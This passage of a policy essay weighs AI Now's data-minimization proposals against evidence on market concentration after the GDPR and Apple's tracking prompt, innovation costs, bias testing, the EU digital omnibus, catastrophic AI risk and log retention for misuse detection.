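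By December 2026 the point about computing power had held up better than the point about data. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google is on AI Now's list of Big Tech firms. Meta is not among the three, despite its enormous store of data on people's social lives. The best models with downloadable weights come from Chinese labs and are some months behind. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, but he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on personal data would not give a newcomer better algorithms or more computing power.

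This could change as AI products collect more about their users. ChatGPT's conversations are first-party data too, and an agent that reads its user's inbox will gather a lot more. But OpenAI and Google would then both have the data advantage, and a limit on first-party data would restrict them both.

### Concentration after the GDPR and Apple's prompt

Data is a more plausible source of power in advertising. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, a short article based on Stucke's paper, Google, Meta and Amazon took 33.8% of advertising spending outside China in 2019 and 51.9% in 2023. Privacy laws were spreading during those years, but that alone doesn't show that the laws helped the three firms.

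Better evidence comes from the weeks after the GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites through that year. They browsed each site as if from France and recorded which outside vendors it connected to the visitor's browser, such as companies that sell ads, host videos or count visitors. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the average site had dropped about two of its 14.5 vendors.

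The sites mostly kept the big vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares. A market with only one firm scores 100², or 10,000, while a market with ten equal firms scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. The index rose from 146 to 171 for all vendors, an increase of 17%, and by 25% for advertising vendors. Sites that had used both Google's ad platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9% of the time. With Google and Facebook excluded, concentration fell by 6%.

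This finding is easy to overstate. Both scores are low, partly because a site can use several vendors at once, and the study didn't measure prices. By the end of 2018, overall concentration was back where it started, and advertising was about 6% more concentrated than before. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have become less careful when they saw no fines. Johnson and colleagues are more cautious about the later figures because the industry was changing quickly anyway.

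Concentration rose by almost exactly the same number of points among sites that had a consent tool as among sites that didn't. The increase therefore seems to have come from the websites' own choices rather than from visitors' decisions about consent.

Another test came in 2021, when Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* compares online shops that relied heavily on Meta's ads with shops that relied on them less. Click-through rates on the most affected ads fell by 37%. The more dependent shops lost 8% to 40% of their revenue relative to the others, depending on the method, and most of the losses fell on smaller shops. *Digital Advertising and Market Structure* uses data on all of Meta's American advertisers and links Apple's change to higher concentration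 and higher product prices.

These two studies are about the companies that buy ads, and they suggest that small shops became less competitive with large ones. That is a real harm, but a different one from Meta or Google gaining power. Meta's ads worked less well, and shops moved some of their spending to Google. Even if Meta lost money, it could still have gained on weaker competitors. Ormerod thinks both Meta and Google gained on smaller platforms such as Snap and Pinterest, because they had enough data left to estimate what they could no longer observe.

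*The Antitrust and Privacy Interface* (Pinto, Sokol and Zhu, 2024) reviewed the empirical research and found a complicated relationship between privacy rules and competition, though regulators often assume the rules help it. The GDPR and Apple studies fit that finding, but they also fit AI Now's warning. In both cases the measured effects came from limits on data moving between companies, and the companies with the most data of their own were better able to cope.

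### Would limits on first-party data work any better?

Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, used to blame consent for the way privacy laws favor large firms, but now calls that account "incomplete". In Ormerod's view, stricter rules that ignore consent and regulate what firms do with data will also tend to help the leading firms if governments use them alone.

Ormerod gives three reasons why limits on data may favor the largest firms. Companies comply with privacy law largely by writing software, and a firm with a billion users can spread the cost more thinly than a firm with a thousand. Limits on data flows also cut challengers off from data that the leaders hold. And only a firm with a great deal of data can infer what the law stops it from collecting.

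These reasons apply well to a general necessity test but less well to a bright-line ban that covers first-party data. Complying with a ban takes little new software. A ban on behavioral advertising would stop the leader from targeting ads with its own records, as well as the challenger from targeting them with bought ones, and guessing at missing data wouldn't help because the ads themselves would be illegal. The 70% loss that British publishers faced would probably be smaller too, since it came from competing against companies that could still personalize ads.

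But neither the GDPR study nor the Apple studies tested such a ban. It could also weaken Meta while leaving Google's main business largely intact. When someone searches for running shoes, Google can choose an ad from the search alone, without using their history. Meta would have more to lose because its users mostly aren't shopping when they scroll.

Ormerod still puts data rules first, because competition can't discipline data practices that customers can't see. People notice the price of a television but not what it records. The proposals include a ban on targeted advertising and taxes on first-party personalization. Ormerod also wants antitrust agencies to break up the largest companies, partly because the rules won't work on firms that can afford to ignore them. Facebook's record $5 billion FTC penalty in 2019 was about a month of its revenue.

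Stucke reaches a similar position by examining the faults of existing laws. Eighteen of the twenty state privacy laws in the 2025 paper let people opt out of targeted advertising and profiling, or soon will, and Stucke argues that these laws help the dominant firms stay dominant. Stucke would require people to opt in to behavioral advertising and would end the legal distinction between first-party and third-party data. These changes would close the gap AI Now worries about, but opting in relies on consent, which AI Now distrusts.

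### Making Google share instead

An American court has ordered data sharing, the remedy AI Now argued against. In September 2025, after finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, it told the company to share its search index with competitors. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to pause the data sharing during the appeal.

Ormerod calls data sharing a "potent tool" for competition but accepts that it takes data further out of people's control. The extent of that loss depends on what Google shares. Its search index is mostly a catalog of web pages and reveals little about people's private lives. Records of what people searched for and clicked on reveal much more, so AI Now's objection is strongest for those records.

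Sharing those records may not do much for competition either. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment with American desktop users. When they made Google users pick a search engine, the share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they paid people to try Bing for two weeks, about a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. Many had evidently thought Bing was worse than it is. The researchers also estimated, using Microsoft's search logs, that access to Google's data would do little for Bing's market share. If that is right, Google's dominance in search owes more to habit and reputation than to its user records, and neither sharing nor deleting those records would weaken it much.

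## What strict limits could cost in innovation and safety

Even if data minimization prevents some harms and weakens some large firms, its drawbacks could outweigh those benefits. Critics usually object that it blocks useful work, because people often find the best use for data years after collecting it. Suppose a hospital keeps blood test results to treat its patients, and a researcher later suspects that a slight drift in the results gives early warning of kidney disease. The researcher wants to train a model on ten years of records. If the hospital has deleted the old results, or the law allows their use only for treatment, the researcher can't use them to test the idea.

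### Purposes found after collection

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, or CIPL (2025), develops this objection in *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle*. CIPL is a think tank inside the Hunton law firm, funded by the firm, more than 85 member companies and other sponsors. Many of those companies would presumably gain from a looser rule, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. CIPL argues against strict readings of data minimization in general, not against AI Now in particular.

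Its main point is that developers can't say in advance which data will matter, because training a model is partly a search for patterns nobody expected. Old traffic data can help predict congestion, and old patient records can improve early diagnosis. Developers may also need to keep training data so that they can fix a bias or a fault that shows up later. CIPL therefore wants regulators to judge necessity in context and to allow new uses that benefit society. It proposes a test with five steps, which the hospital could apply like this:

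1. Define the purpose and a measure of success, such as catching most cases of kidney disease a year earlier.
2. Consider less intrusive methods, such as a sample of the records or synthetic data, and explain why they fall short.
3. Show that the amount of data is necessary, by testing how much worse the model gets with less and whether the gains from more level off.
4. Keep the data only as long as the work needs it, and plan how to delete or anonymize it.
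5. Name the people responsible, and review the decision as the system changes.

Regulators can still refuse a request for data under a flexible test. CIPL cites a pharmaceutical company that wanted the records of every active patient at the medical centers in a prostate cancer research project. Most of those patients did not have the disease, and France's privacy regulator refused the request.

But that company had to ask a regulator first. Most companies would run CIPL's test on themselves, which leaves them the same room for interpretation that AI Now criticized in the GDPR. The third step is also hard to apply, because a developer may need all the data to find out how much of it was unnecessary, as the experiments on image datasets showed.

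Most of AI Now's bright-line rules, such as bans on targeted ads or workplace biometrics, would not affect the hospital's kidney research. One option that the AI Now Institute listed in 2023 might, because it would limit the use of sensitive data, including medical records, for any secondary purpose. That rule would need an exception for research. The GDPR has one, which treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if researchers follow certain safeguards.

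AI Now argues that the conflict is exaggerated. Kak told both congressional committees that privacy and innovation are "mutually reinforcing", and asked the senators whether a "scramble for reckless growth by a handful of surveillance monopolies" really counts as innovation. The AI Now Institute also wrote in 2023 that nothing about AI is inevitable, recalling that facial recognition had seemed unstoppable in 2018 until local campaigns persuaded cities to ban it.

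This answer works well for a product like Microsoft's Recall, which many people would happily do without. It is weaker for the hospital, where nobody is being reckless and strict limits would mean losing a discovery. Kak mostly cites bad products that a privacy law would have discouraged rather than good ones it would have encouraged.

### What the GDPR did to apps and firms

The best-known evidence of lost innovation is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47.2%.

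The apps that disappeared had few users, so the missing new ones matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues conclude that developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a law that deters new apps also deters some that would have succeeded. They estimate that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, falls by 32% in the long run.

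Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had caused much of the exit of apps from its store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it began removing outdated apps. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop.

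The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because Janßen and colleagues found that new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. But they had no control group. Among apps from EU developers, 42.1% disappeared in the year after the GDPR took effect, while the figures for six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but another worldwide cause would have produced much the same numbers. Their survey of 650 German developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

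In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used a large cloud-computing company's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and used 15% less computing. By their estimate, the law had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data.

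Data is a small part of what most firms spend money on, so total production costs rose by about 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for services and 0.1% for manufacturers. Across the EU industries in the study, this still adds up to €18.1 billion a year. Demirer and colleagues left out multinationals and did not try to measure lost innovation, so their small figure doesn't rule out the large one for apps.

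Neither study tested a bright-line rule. The GDPR made firms keep records of how they process personal data, answer requests from individuals, report breaches and often appoint a data protection officer. A ban on emotion recognition at work would require none of this from a firm that doesn't use the technology, so a narrow ban would probably burden firms less than either study suggests.

A ban on behavioral advertising could cost app developers more than the GDPR did. Ads brought in just over two thirds of app revenue between 2016 and 2019. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on ads said their revenue had fallen, even though the GDPR still allowed targeted ads with consent. Developers could sell untargeted ads instead, but no developer in either study had to rely on them, so it's unclear how much they would bring in.

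### Testing for bias

Limits on sensitive data can also make discrimination harder to find. Suppose an employer's software screens 1,000 applicants and accepts 300. If the employer has recorded each applicant's sex, it might discover that the software accepted 240 of 600 men (40%) but only 60 of 400 women (15%). Without those records, it can see only the overall acceptance rate of 30%.

CIPL uses hiring as its example too, and argues that an employer may need data on race and gender to make the software fair. It also cites a paper by two German regulators, in Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, who say that using large datasets to reduce harmful bias does not violate data minimization.

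In the House testimony, Kak asked for assessments of whether an AI system harms particular groups, and for a ban on using data to discriminate. Both are hard to enforce without knowing who belongs to which group. Yet one of AI Now's own proposals would restrict secondary uses of sensitive data, which include checking old hiring records for racial bias.

Lawmakers have mostly allowed for bias testing through exceptions. The ADPPA's ban on discriminatory uses of data exempted companies testing their own systems for discrimination. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, let developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, use sensitive data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. They had to restrict access to the data and delete it afterward. A 2026 package of amendments to the Act also permits some use of sensitive data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament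 and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

These exceptions work well for testing, which may need only a few thousand people's details for a short time. They work less well for training, where a developer may want far more data and want to keep it. Even with an exception, an employer that has no data on applicants' race would have to ask them for it, and some would understandably refuse.

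### The EU's digital omnibus

The EU is now deciding how far to loosen the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data and AI laws that it said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The changes to the AI Act moved quickly, and Parliament approved them in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The changes to the GDPR have been much harder to agree on.

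Besides making it easier to justify AI training without consent, the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Law firm Loyens & Loeff's summary, *The Digital Omnibus*, explains that information would no longer count as personal data for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the person. The GDPR, including its data minimization requirement, would then not apply to that company's use of the information.

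By late May, national governments were discussing a draft without three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including the new definition, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). A June draft also dropped the clause on AI training, iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reports. Ireland then took over the chair of the Council, where the governments negotiate, and AI training came back into the proposal. The governments agreed on their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position would open up personal data for AI training, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

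Maximilian Schrems had already spoken out against the plan in September. After the vote, his group noyb condemned the change in *AI* as "digital expropriation" and said it created "massive loopholes for AI". The group objects to secondary use, in which a company would train on posts people wrote for their friends without asking them. Critics on the other side doubt that the reform will achieve much. Truth on the Market argues that the regulators who turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" would read any new exemptions just as narrowly.

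The GDPR changes are not yet law. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a text. The changes could also affect the right of access that Uber drivers used in Amsterdam. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study found the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

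### Dangers that don't depend on personal data

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI object that data minimization wouldn't address the worst dangers, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or AI that escapes human control. A model can learn virology from textbooks and journal articles without using anyone's private information, and deleting customer records wouldn't make it easier to control. This objection applies to any plan that governs AI mainly through personal data, not just to AI Now's.

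Some researchers would regulate computing power instead. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that advanced chips are easy to detect and count, and that very few companies make them. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the training data was about. The developer then has to assess and reduce serious dangers. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing.

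Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering didn't hurt the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question.

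Like AI Now's data minimization, safety filtering controls what an AI system can do by controlling its data. But the two would remove very different things, since a privacy filter takes out data like a stranger's phone number, while a safety filter takes out data like a paper on making a virus spread more easily.

The AI Now Institute complained in 2023 that excitement about AI was drawing energy toward "far-off hypotheticals and away from the task at hand". It didn't say which hypotheticals it meant, but its report opens by mentioning the "increasingly dire prognoses" about AI in the headlines. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so "far-off" is harder to defend. The remark also fails as a defense of data minimization, because a distant risk can still need a different tool. AI Now gives a better reply elsewhere in the report, where it asks that companies prove their systems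 are fit for release. That requirement, which is separate from data minimization, could cover weapons and loss of control.

### Keeping records to catch misuse

Limits on retention could also hinder safety work. Suppose someone planning an attack asks a chatbot one innocent-looking question a week for three months. If the company deletes every chat after 30 days, it never has more than four or five of the thirteen questions at once and may miss the pattern. After an attack, investigators would find only the last few questions.

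AI companies already keep different records for different periods. Under the consumer terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, it keeps chats for 30 days if users don't let it train on them and for up to five years if they do. It can keep chats its systems flag for breaking its rules for up to two years. OpenAI has by default kept logs from its developer API for up to 30 days to check for abuse.

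The law sometimes requires companies to keep records. The EU's AI Act requires them to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, although the 2026 amendments postpone the rules for those systems. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary chatbots. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, because The New York Times wanted evidence for its copyright suit.

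A strict data law can still let companies keep data for security. The ADPPA's permitted purposes included responding to security incidents and preventing illegal activity, so a company could have kept some logs for those reasons. AI Now worried that a company could stretch such a reason to keep everything forever. Security can also be hard to separate from other reasons for keeping data. Anthropic said that its five-year retention period for users who allow training would also help it detect misuse, but a person planning harm can simply refuse to allow training and get the 30-day period, so safety alone doesn't explain the rule.

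A narrower exception would let a company keep flagged chats for a fixed time, but require it to store them apart from its other data and bar it from using them for training or ads. Most of the protection would come from these limits on use. The company would still lose any dangerous chats its systems had failed to flag.

Stored records are a danger too. Kak reminded the House committee that the Taliban had obtained biometric data on Afghan citizens from US-managed databases. Nobody can steal data that a company never collected or has already deleted, and CIPL agrees that holding less data gives attackers less to target. Five years of someone's chats, including questions about illness, money and divorce, would be much more useful to a blackmailer than the last 30 days. If some of the 26% drop in storage that Demirer and colleagues measured was personal data, European firms had less of it to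 lose, a possible benefit that the researchers did not try to measure.
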